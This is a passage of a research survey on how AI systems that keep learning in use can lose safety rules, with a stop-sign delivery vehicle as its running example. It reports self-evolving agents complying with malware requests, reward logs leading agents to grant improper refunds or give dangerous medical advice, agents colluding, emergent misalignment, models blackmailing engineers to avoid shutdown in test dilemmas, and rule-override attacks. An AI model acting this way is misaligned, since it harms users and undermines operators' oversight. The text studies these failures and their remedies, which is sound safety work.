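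| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Malware requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

**Weights.** In Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. All four versions that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, as did AgentGen, a planning agent based on the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Safety declined gradually in the two models they tracked over 200 training steps. They inspected one model's self-generated data and found only coding tasks and nothing harmful. When they fine-tuned the original model directly on the correct solutions, it answered safely 52.25% of the time, compared with 63.5% after the usual reinforcement learning. They suspect that the pressure to optimise is a root cause, but this comparison changes the training method more than the amount of pressure.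 It is better evidence that training on harmless data can make a model less safe.

Another test used SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks of increasing difficulty. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards, it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the sites.

**Memory.** SE-Agent worked on a set of 50 ordinary software repairs over three rounds and recorded strategies that had helped, with no change to its weights. Shao and colleagues then gave the model those strategies and asked it for 160 pieces of malicious code. It refused 87 of the requests with the memory, compared with 159 without it.

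**Workflow.** AFlow searches for the arrangement of model calls that scores best on coding problems. It began with a single call and ended with three independent attempts, followed by a step that picked the best one. That last step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malware request can be the most dangerous. In one case it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed messages.

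**Tools.** An agent can write a small program for one job and reuse it in another where it is unsafe. Across eight models and 25 test cases, this or a similar failure happened 65.5% of the time on average. One agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Shao and colleagues also offered agents popular GitHub projects into which they had inserted malicious code. The most cautious of six models rejected 7.28% of these projects. The tests have no baseline from before the agents collected tools, so they show that collecting tools is dangerous but not that the agents became less careful.

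A developer who tracked only performance would have approved most of these changes. SE-Agent's success rate on software repairs rose from 46% to 60%, and the 7B Absolute-Zero model's score on a maths benchmark rose from 64.8% to 74.4%.

The remedies took little effort and only partly worked. To repair the weights, Shao and colleagues added a round of safety training on 1,000 examples, which recovered about three percentage points. To reduce the influence of stored memories, they told the agent to treat them as references and make its own decision. This restored just over a quarter of SE-Agent's lost refusals without reducing its success on software repairs. A safety instruction in AFlow's selection step recovered about a quarter of its lost refusals. The largest gain came from telling agents to check outside projects for safety, which raised the share of malicious projects that one model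 rejected from 7.28% to 69%. Shao and colleagues also proposed scanning the tools that agents write for themselves, but did not test this.

### How a rewarded action becomes a precedent

The unsafe actions by advice and service agents in the table came from a different kind of memory, a log of earlier cases. Each entry records what a user asked, what the agent did and how the user rated it. When a new request arrives, the system puts these entries into the model's context as examples of what to do. The log doesn't record whether a rule allowed the action. Unlike a court's precedent, an entry also gives no reasons that would limit it to similar cases.

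In one test, the log showed a 99.5% success rate for refunds and 2% for explaining company policy. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, the agent issued a refund. It justified this in writing by citing an earlier case in which someone had asked about returns, received an unrequested refund and given a score of 99. In a medical test, the log showed very low ratings from people the agent had sent to hospital for what proved to be false alarms. When a user reported a gunshot wound to the chest, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest and deep breathing.

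Shao and colleagues wrote these logs by hand, with very lopsided statistics, and told the agents that success meant a high rating. The tests show that a log can override a model's judgement, but not how often real logs would. They also ran a service agent through 100 simulated conversations in which it built its own log. It behaved safely until round 60 and then abruptly got worse. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. A single entry may do this much harm between two checks, which leaves a developer less time to notice than a gradual decline would.

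The stakes made some difference. Claude Sonnet 4 told the wounded user to call an ambulance, noting that the low ratings seemed to come from cases that weren't emergencies. It acted unsafely in none of the ten financial cases but in all ten customer-service cases. An agent may therefore keep rules whose purpose is obvious and lose those that look like minor procedure. Stopping at a stop sign when the junction is empty could easily look like minor procedure. If the delivery vehicle kept a trip log, each rolling stop would add an entry recording four seconds saved and no complaints.

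The log also lacks the worst outcomes because, as Shao and colleagues point out, patients who are seriously harmed after bad advice often can't leave a rating.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler version of this loop in *Alignment Tipping Process*. After each decision d_r and reward R_r, their system added the pair to a history, H_r = H_(r−1) ∪ {(d_r, R_r)}, and put the history into the next prompt. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool for maths problems. Using the tool subtracted 0.7 units from the reward, and reasoning without it subtracted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one.

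When the model can solve an easy problem with or without the tool, it earns a profit of 0.5 with the tool and 1.0 without it. On a hard problem, using the tool increases expected profit if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. A history of easy problems shows only that the tool lowers profit on easy problems. Over five rounds of easy problems, one trained version's tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. This experiment is about a trained habit, since reasoning without a tool breaks no safety rule. The delivery vehicle's history would have a similar gap, since nobody is coming at most stop signs.

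The second experiment is closer to learning from observation. Eight agents decided at the same time whether to collude, and each then saw what all the others had done. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and if too few did, each colluder lost 20%. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. Colluding therefore increases an agent's capital on average if the chance that enough agents collude is above 50%. With a threshold of four colluders, training against collusion cut the rate from 76.8% to 35.7% at first. When the threshold was two or four, early successes drew in more agents, and the rate rose again over three rounds despite the training. When the threshold was six or eight, early failures discouraged collusion.

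### When the reward checks the rule

Continual learning can also strengthen a rule. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a continual learning service. A company connects its agent to a model over the internet, and the service trains a small set of added weights on the agent's conversations while the agent keeps working. The service stores each conversation for a while so that training can use it several times.

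The test used Qwen3-8B and 100 scenarios, each with several rules in the system prompt, such as never revealing a codeword or always replying in formal English. A second model had three attempts to make Qwen3-8B break a rule, and learned from each failure. A program checked the answers, and training rewarded Qwen3-8B for following every rule. Without learning, it resisted 27.2% of the attacks. When it kept feedback from earlier attacks as text in its prompt, it resisted 24.1%, so that kind of memory didn't help. The best of three methods for updating weights raised the figure to 75.2%, and to 61.2% on scenarios the model had not yet trained on.

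Fallah and colleagues tested one safety property, resistance to attempts to override an operator's rules, and rewarded the model for it. They did not separately test whether the model still refused harmful requests, and they measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind. The experiment shows that frequent weight updates can reinforce a rule if compliance is checked at every update, but not what happens to a rule that is never checked, as in the self-training experiments. Even the best version failed about a quarter of the time, far too often for a hard rule.

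### When bad conduct in one area spreads

A system that learns in use will also pick up some conduct that really is bad, and in language models the effects can spread well beyond the original situation. This is called *emergent misalignment*. As *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model in one narrow domain can make it misbehave broadly. Their training examples were insecure code, which a coding agent that learned from careless programmers would often see.

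*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), a benchmark, distinguishes emergent misalignment from the loss of refusals. A model that has lost its refusals does harm when a user asks for it, whereas an emergently misaligned model can behave badly in conversations unrelated to its training. Emergent misalignment has appeared across model families, sizes and training methods, including methods that train only a very small set of added weights. The benchmark measures eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. Without that comparison, a tester could mistake existing faults or a general loss of ability for emergent misalignment.

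Researchers still disagree about why the conduct spreads. One explanation is that the model already contains something like a bad character, and narrow training activates it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers some of the strongest evidence for this. The team found a small group of directions in the model's internal activity that carried the bad behaviour. When they removed those directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, and the answers became more coherent. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions they had found to a model that had received no harmful training made it misbehave.

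Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that much depends on the model's state before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning damaged answers to some questions more than others, and the model's internal activity beforehand helped predict which answers would get worse. They tried several training schedules, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

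Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. Developers should therefore be wary of relying on a quick repair.

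Tests can also miss the problem. In work described in *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues diluted harmful data with good data or followed it with harmless training. The resulting models passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the harmful examples. A batch of records from real use is likely to contain a similar mix of good and harmful data. To find this kind of damage, a tester needs to know what the batch contained and use prompts that resemble its worst material.

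All of this evidence comes from language models, which have learned many kinds of human character from text. It gives no reason to expect a driving network that copied rolling stops to start speeding as well.

### Whether a trained character would hold

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that developers will lose control over how their models generalise if most training happens during use. In the laboratory, a company can remove a task that rewards cheating and add safety examples to balance the rest. After release, the model trains on whatever work its users give it, and the goal becomes doing that work well. The essay compares this with how jobs change people. Staff who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and salespeople may get better at manipulating others. The essay also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an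 agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

The argument requires only that some jobs reward bad conduct and that the learner can move far from its approved version. Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions when it should have been editing code, which shows that rewards from real use can teach a model the wrong behavior even when the company watches them closely.

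The essay expresses cautious optimism about "character training", which developers now use to try to give a model stable values and a consistent personality instead of a list of forbidden requests. If the character is strong enough, later training may add skills without displacing it. A developer could also repeat a small amount of character training every day, before each updated version goes back into use.

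Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide the best available test of the first part in *Teaching Claude Why*. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and used fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

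Training on conversations in which the model advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on the best of those datasets, used about one twenty-eighth as much text, and improved behaviour more on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude (its statement of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results support the idea that teaching character generalises better than training on examples of correct behaviour.

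Kutasov and colleagues tested later training by putting four versions of a small model through reinforcement learning. Three had first been trained on the constitution, and they kept their advantage over the fourth and continued to improve. But the reinforcement learning used tasks chosen to make the model less harmful, so it encouraged the same character as the earlier training. A deployed agent would train on unrelated tasks, some of which would reward breaking a rule. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in settings that encourage cheating. Anthropic acknowledges the same gap in a 2026 project on automating alignment training, which did not test whether the gains last through extensive training on other tasks.

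Some indirect evidence suggests that character survives more than this. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, even though it also trains those models for many other skills. But Anthropic selects that training, while the essay is about training that happens without anyone selecting it. The character also seems to depend partly on the model's name. In one of the dilemmas, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as companies often do with their agents.

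There is less evidence for the daily top-up. The closest comparison is the round of safety training that Shao and colleagues added after self-training, which recovered only about three points. They used a single small round of ordinary safety examples, and Kutasov's results suggest that examples with reasons would do better. To test the top-up directly, researchers could train two copies of a model with a strong character on months of real work, including some jobs that reward breaking a rule. Only one copy would also get daily character training. The researchers would periodically test how well both copies follow rules that neither the work nor the character training mentions.

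## Writing the rules and deciding what an observed violation teaches

A developer needs a program that can recognise violations, both to filter them out of training records and to tell whether an update has weakened a rule. Traffic law is rarely precise enough for a program to apply, so the developer has to turn each rule into conditions that a computer can check.

### From a sentence to a formula

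A checkable rule specifies when it applies, what the vehicle must do, which exceptions it allows, how it ranks against other rules and how to measure a violation. For the stop sign, a developer might write:

| Part | Stop-sign rule |
|---|---|
| Condition | The vehicle comes within 30 metres of a stop line that applies to its lane |
| Required behaviour | Stand still behind the line for at least one second, then wait for a safe gap before crossing |
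| Exception | A police officer waves the vehicle through |
| Rank | Below avoiding a collision, above arriving on time |
| Measure of violation | The vehicle's lowest speed before it crossed the line |

The developer chose the 30 metres and the one second. The UK Highway Code rule quoted in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) tells drivers to stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap, but gives no minimum time. Tesla's 2023 recall, which was partly about how long its cars stood still, shows that such numbers matter. *REDriver* (2024), a system that enforces traffic rules while a vehicle drives, also uses adjustable distances and times where the law is vague.

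Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues start by collecting a rule's legal sources, including court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then rewrite the rule in ordinary language that specifies when it applies, before expressing it in logic. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, covers German intersections with traffic lights, with signs and with neither.

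Temporal logic is a notation for stating what must happen over time. It adds a few operators to "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). G means "always" and F means "eventually". A U B means A stays true until B becomes true, and B must become true at some point. A W B is the same except that B may never become true, in which case A stays true forever.

The 2021 paper on junction rules paraphrases the Highway Code informally: at a stop sign, the vehicle should always stop at the junction until there is a safe gap. A programmer who translated that word for word would write "stopped U gap", which has a loophole. If the junction is empty when the vehicle arrives, there is already a safe gap, so the vehicle has nothing to wait for and can roll straight through. A safer version makes the stop itself the condition for crossing:

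G( approach → ( ¬cross W ( halted ∨ waved ) ) )

G( ( enter ∧ ¬waved ) → gap )

Here "approach" is true when the vehicle comes within 30 metres of the line, "enter" is true at the moment it starts to cross, and "cross" is true while any part of it is over the line. "Halted" means it has stood still behind the line for a second, and "waved" means an officer is waving it through. The first formula means the vehicle never crosses before it has halted or an officer has waved it on. The second means it starts to cross only when there is a safe gap or an officer is waving it on.

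*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) recommends dividing a rule into a premise and a conclusion and putting any exceptions in the premise. The first formula instead has "waved" in the conclusion, because a stop-sign rule with that exception in the premise would miss an officer who steps into the road after the vehicle has come within 30 metres.

*NeuroSTAR* (2026), a system that translates traffic law into temporal logic automatically, puts the exception in both places. Under the Virginia law it uses as an example, drivers must pull over clear of any junction when an emergency vehicle approaches with its lights and siren on, and stay there until it has passed, unless a police officer directs otherwise. But the formula only requires the car to do this "eventually", with no deadline, so a driver who ignored an ambulance and parked at the roadside ten minutes later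 would satisfy it.

NeuroSTAR captured the necessary timing for only 83.9% of the sections of Virginia law that its developers evaluated. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* describes keeping a digital rule true to the original's intent as an unresolved problem. It proposes proving that different versions of a rule are equivalent, and checking the rule against a model of possible behaviour. A developer can also catch many mistakes by writing down some drives that should fail, such as the one where the driver parks late, and checking that the formula rejects them.

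Signal temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, so "eventually" can become "within ten seconds". *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, uses this logic to give each drive a robustness score, which is positive if the vehicle satisfied the rule and negative if it didn't. If a vehicle counts as stopped below 0.1 metres per second, its score at a stop sign is 0.1 minus its lowest speed before the line. Rolling through at 2 mph scores −0.79, and driving through at 15 mph scores −6.6. A developer with thousands of violations to review can use the scores to start with the worst.

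### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes a vehicle can't obey every rule at once. A delivery vehicle behind a double-parked van may have to cross a solid line, pass too close to the van, or wait. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled such conflicts.

A rule in a rulebook is a function r that gives each possible outcome x a number r(x), which is zero if the outcome complies and higher for worse violations. The developer then ranks the rules, though some pairs can stay unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

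A gain on a lower-ranked rule therefore can't make up for violating a higher-ranked one. If stopping ranks above punctuality, the vehicle won't roll through a stop sign to save time, however late it is. Adding up weighted penalties doesn't give the same protection, because a large enough saving can outweigh any finite penalty.

The choice of measure also affects what the vehicle does. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest counting the seconds spent above the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the largest excess speed. Ten seconds at 50 km/h is worse than two seconds at 75 km/h on the first measure (10 versus 2), but better on the second (50 versus 60). They advise against a yes-or-no measure, because a vehicle that has to exceed the limit would then have no reason to do so briefly.

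Their example of passing an obstacle applies to the double-parked van if the lane boundary is a solid line. In the table, a 1 marks each rule that a path breaks.

| Path | Stuck behind the van | Too close to the van | Over the solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the line and leave room | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this example, getting past ranks highest, so both ways of passing are better than waiting. The choice between them depends on how the developer ranks the other two rules. In planning tests for a Renault Zoe, the vehicle crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked higher. When lane keeping ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and passed close to the stopped vehicle. A rule against collisions would rank above all of these, so the delivery vehicle would wait if a car were coming the other way.

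The rule against crossing the solid line still applies. The vehicle crosses it only to avoid breaking a more important rule, so it has no reason to cross once the van has gone. A vehicle trained to imitate other drivers might learn only that people often cross solid lines.

The ranking of rules can also affect who gets hurt. In another of nuTonomy's tests, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the other lane, where it had more room to brake and the impact was slower. When the rulebook ranked at-fault collisions as worse, the car stayed in its lane and had a faster collision with the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation should settle such priorities, rather than engineers. Their production system had about 15 rules, and they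 estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

They also let a vehicle learn some quantities from local drivers, such as how much clearance to leave when passing. They argue that this can't compromise safety, even if someone supplies malicious data, because the safety rules take priority over what the vehicle learns. That is true only if learning can't alter the safety rules and the vehicle can reliably predict when it would break them. For example, if a vehicle has learned to pass cyclists with 30 centimetres of clearance, a rule against collisions will prevent a crash with a wobbling cyclist only if the vehicle predicts the wobble in time.

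### What a rolling driver is evidence of

When the delivery vehicle sees a driver roll past a stop sign, what it can learn depends on which of three explanations is correct. If the rule doesn't apply, for example because the sign is for another lane, the vehicle can change what it does at that sign. If an exception applies, such as an officer waving traffic through, the vehicle can learn to recognise the gesture. If the driver broke the rule, the vehicle has learned how people drive there, which is no reason to change its own driving.

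Exceptions are usually too rare to explain many rolling stops. If officers wave traffic through at one approach in 500, and 80% of drivers roll through the others, only about one rolling stop in 400 is excused. By contrast, many of the drivers who cross a solid line may be going around a van that blocks their lane.

It is harder to tell whether a rule applies at all. Suppose the vehicle starts out 95% sure that it has to stop at a certain junction, then sees 10 of 12 drivers roll through. It assumes that 90% of drivers would roll if there were no rule. The probability of this sequence of observations would then be

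A = 0.9^10 × 0.1^2 ≈ 0.0035

If the rule does apply and a share v of drivers break it, the probability is

B = v^10 × (1 − v)^2

Bayes' rule combines these with the starting belief:

P(no rule) = 0.05A / (0.05A + 0.95B)

The answer depends almost entirely on v, the share of drivers who the vehicle assumes would break the rule.

| Assumed v | B | Belief that there is no rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0000029 | 98% |
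| 48% | 0.00018 | 51% |
| 80% | 0.0043 | 4% |

A vehicle that assumes most drivers obey the law infers that there is no rule, because so many violations would be unlikely if there were one. A vehicle that expects most drivers to roll through anyway remains confident that the rule exists. More observations widen the disagreement. If 100 of 120 drivers roll through, the first vehicle becomes almost certain that there is no rule, while the second's estimated probability of no rule falls below 1%.

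The vehicle could treat v as unknown and weight every value equally, which would give a probability of about 14% that there is no rule, but equal weighting is also an assumption. Watching the junction shows how often drivers roll, but not how often they *would* roll if a rule applied. To estimate that from other junctions, the vehicle would first need someone to tell it which of them have the rule.

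A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) draws a similar distinction between what people do, which anyone can learn by watching, and what people think others *should* do, which nobody can observe directly. People guess the latter from stable behaviour, infer it from punishments or hear it from someone. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls what agents do "descriptive norms" and what others explicitly reinforce "injunctive norms". Punishment helps little at stop signs, because the vehicle's cameras will rarely see a driver receive a fine.

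The workshop paper warns that explicit instructions can also be wrong or malicious. The developer should take the stop rule from the traffic code and an official record of signs, not from text that appears on camera or in a user's message. The system can then start with effectively 100% belief in the rule, and no number of drivers rolling through the stop changes that. The vehicle can still report that 10 of 12 drivers rolled through, so that a person can check whether the authorities have removed the sign.

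### Inferring rules from behaviour

Many expectations, such as how a care home wants a robot to move around its common room, have no official source. Researchers have developed several ways to infer such rules from behaviour, but most of these methods assume that the people being observed follow the rules.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for things that people could have gained by doing but never did. They assume that someone takes a route ξ with a probability proportional to e^R(ξ), where R is the reward for that route. A constraint makes some routes impossible. If those routes had a combined probability of p, ruling them out makes N observed trips more likely by a factor of

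(1 / (1 − p))^N

This applies only if none of the observed trips used a forbidden route. If any did, the observations would be impossible under the constraint, so the method rejects the constraint.

For example, suppose drivers would roll through 90% of the time if no rule forbade it. If 12 drivers all stop, those observations are a trillion times as likely with the rule as without it. If 11 stop and one rolls through, the rule's likelihood is zero. A single violation therefore prevents the method from inferring the rule, however many people obey it.

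Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds constraints one at a time and stops when another would barely improve its explanation of the demonstrations. On a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 example trips, it found most of the real constraints. It missed a ban on a diagonal move that was rarely worth making, because avoiding a useless action is no evidence of a rule. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the space, but it also marked three places as obstacles that people had happened to avoid. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the algorithm requires every demonstration to comply with the constraints, and they suggest relaxing this requirement in later work.

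*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of constraints with a neural network so the method works for continuous movement. It also assumed the expert obeys the constraints. In two tests, simulated robots could move backwards more easily than forwards, but a hidden rule forbade them to go too far back. The learners came to follow the rule and performed as well as the expert. The researchers then gave the constraint learned from a four-legged robot to a different robot and to a copy of the original with two legs disabled. Both performed at expert level. Constraints learned by two simpler methods also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the robots did worse at their tasks than robots with no constraints.

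These methods also need to know what people want. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. A driver may stop because of the sign or because she wants time to look at her map. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming they know the reward and looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the rest of the behaviour.

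Even then, the method may learn something other than the rule. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that it recovers the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures themselves. A careful driver never does 40 mph five metres before a stop line, because the car couldn't stop in time. The inferred constraint therefore forbids that speed at that distance, as well as crossing the line. How much it forbids depends on the car's brakes, so a constraint learned from cars may be too loose for a loaded lorry.

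A method that learns rules from what people usually do could make a violation compulsory. Müller, Böcking and Färber (2022), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations*, build a decision tree from demonstrations they assume to be safe. They turn its branches into readable rules and keep the ones that apply often enough and predict the expert's action reliably enough. A separate layer then changes any action that breaks a rule. This greatly improved a random agent's score at balancing a simulated pole. But with their 95% reliability threshold, demonstrations from a town where 96% of drivers roll through stop signs could produce the rule "do not stop here", and the layer would override a vehicle that tried to stop.

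*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a learner that allows for occasional violations. It assumes that most others comply with a shared set of norms, and updates its belief in each of 68 possible norms as it watches them. In a simulated orchard, it watched three experienced agents follow five norms for 300 steps. It found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. It therefore held about four correct norms and nine false ones. For example, it concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty. The others cleaned the river before it got that dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move in those conditions.

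The learner also missed a real duty. Farmers were supposed to pay the agents who cleaned the river, but they had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed to do so in time. After 300 steps, the learner was only 40% sure that the duty existed, and it often concluded that there was none. In a longer experiment, new agents replaced old ones and learned from those still present. A ban on overpicking apples passed down quickly, but the population eventually forgot all its duties to act.

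Language models can struggle to work out unfamiliar norms from observation, even though they have read so much about human customs. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 50 arbitrary norms that they couldn't already know. Each model spent 200 steps as a newcomer in a simulated place, such as a café or clothing shop, where a red X marked anyone who broke the hidden norm. It then had to complete new tasks without a violation. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 55.3% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 44%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of its difficulty was in working out the norm.

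The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from those of others, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. A delivery vehicle can't safely learn its rules by breaking them. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as a rule that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but dropped the rule only after it was penalized itself.

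In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell an enforced norm from a habit. A model joined a group of agents who shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden norm, such as using a certain symbol. Individual agents also had habits that nobody enforced. The model copied those too, and models that followed the norm better generally copied more of the habits. The researchers then limited answers to 200 words and gave some agents wasteful habits, such as starting with a sonnet. The model still copied them, even though this left little room for the answer. The best model's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

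Li and colleagues got a better result in a similar check. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and added an irrelevant behaviour that all the other agents shared. The model never mistook this behaviour for the norm, and kept its perfect score on six of the eight. The red X may explain some of the difference, since it marked each violation immediately, whereas Wynn and colleagues' agents only refused to respond. Drivers get even less feedback, because usually nothing happens when someone rolls through an empty junction.

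Rules inferred from behaviour are still useful as suggestions. A robot that notices staff never enter a certain room can stay out too and ask why. If it infers a rule that doesn't exist, it will usually just be too cautious. Letting it remove a rule because people seem to ignore that rule is much riskier, so removal should need human approval.

### What to do with the records

Once the developer has a written rule, a program can use it to flag violations in the training records. The developer can then delete those records, change the recorded action to the correct one, or give them less weight in training. However, the program will miss some violations, and these will remain in the training data.

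Suppose the fleet collects a million observations of drivers at stop signs, and 30% are violations. A detector catches 95% of the violations but also flags 2% of the clean records. If the developer deletes every flagged record, 285,000 violations and 14,000 clean records disappear. The remaining 701,000 records include 15,000 violations, or about 2.1%. The table compares this with the other options, using the same detector.

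| What the developer does with flagged records | Violations left, as a share of training weight | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | The vehicle learns the local habit |
| Gives them a tenth of the normal weight | 6.0% | Every violation still counts a little |
| Deletes them | 2.1% | Loses unusual but lawful driving |
| Changes the action to a full stop | 1.5% | The rest of the recording no longer fits |

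Deleting cuts the violation rate by more than 90%, but 2.1% is still far too high for a hard rule. A fleet that matched that rate and passed 200,000 stop signs a day would roll through about 4,300 of them. To get the rate down to one in a thousand, the detector would have to catch about 99.8% of violations. Adding a second, equally good detector would reduce the rate to about 0.1% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In practice, both would probably miss many of the same violations, such as those at night or behind a lorry.

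The average can also hide a concentration of errors. If 5,000 of the missed violations were among 20,000 records from badly lit junctions, a quarter of the drivers in those records would be rolling through. The vehicle could then learn to roll through those junctions and still pass most tests. The clean records that the detector wrongly flags are also unlikely to be a random sample. They may include most of the cases in which an officer waved a driver through, and the vehicle needs those cases to learn the exception.

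Relabelling keeps the recorded situation but replaces the driver's action with the correct one. This is especially useful if lawful examples are rare. It is easy when each record has a single label, such as "stop" or "go". In a video, though, the frames after the relabelled moment show a car that has already crossed the line, so the developer also has to produce a realistic recording of the car stopping and waiting. Relabelling does harm if the driver had a valid excuse. For example, if an officer was waving the driver on, relabelling teaches the vehicle to stop anyway.

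Giving records less weight makes most sense when the detector is unsure. A record with a 60% chance of being a violation could count for 40% of a normal one. There are also methods for learning from people of mixed ability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes one that infers goals from imperfect and varied demonstrations. But skill is a poor guide to lawfulness, since a skilled driver may still roll through a junction where the law requires a stop.

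### Predicting others without copying them

Deleting violations from all the vehicle's training would create another danger. The vehicle also has to predict what other drivers will do, and 30% of them roll through stop signs. If it learned to predict from the cleaned records, it would predict that only about 2% do, and might pull out in front of a car that wasn't going to stop.

The developer can avoid this by using the records for two separate purposes. A prediction model learns from all of them, including the violations, and estimates what each nearby driver will do next. Another component proposes actions for the vehicle, and a rulebook ranks them using the written rules and those predictions. If the model predicts that another driver will roll through, the vehicle waits longer at the line. It still makes a full stop itself, because the prediction doesn't change what the rule requires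 of it.

Prediction and control are harder to keep separate if one network does both, because training it to predict rolling stops also changes the weights that control the vehicle. The developer can tag each record as lawful or unlawful, train on all of them, and ask the network only for lawful actions when it drives. This still depends on the detector, since any violation it misses is tagged as lawful.

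Agents with text memories need the same separation. The note "drivers on this street do not stop" could be read as a warning about other drivers or as advice on how to drive. A safer note would be "other drivers may not stop here, but this vehicle must still stop fully". Similarly, a coding agent could record that a team often skips security reviews and check its code more carefully, without treating the habit as permission to skip reviews itself.

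## Limiting how far learning can move the system

Filtering leaves some violations in the training records, and even training on clean records can make a network forget a rule. A developer therefore also needs to limit how far an update can move the system, whatever data it learns from. The weakest methods only discourage certain changes, while the strongest prove that no change within a set range can break the rule.

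### A penalty on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes it costly for training to change the weights that mattered most for an earlier task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). Suppose a network has learned task A and has weights θ_A. To teach it task B, the developer minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

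L_B is the loss on the new task (task B), λ sets how much the old task (task A) counts, and F_i estimates how important weight i was to task A. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back toward its old value, and the springs are stiffer on the more important weights. The method relies on large networks having many weight settings that work equally well, so there is probably a good solution to task B near the solution to task A.

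To estimate F_i, the developer runs the trained network on N examples from task A and measures how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of the action taken:

F_i ≈ (1/N) Σ (∂ log π(y_n | x_n) / ∂θ_i)²

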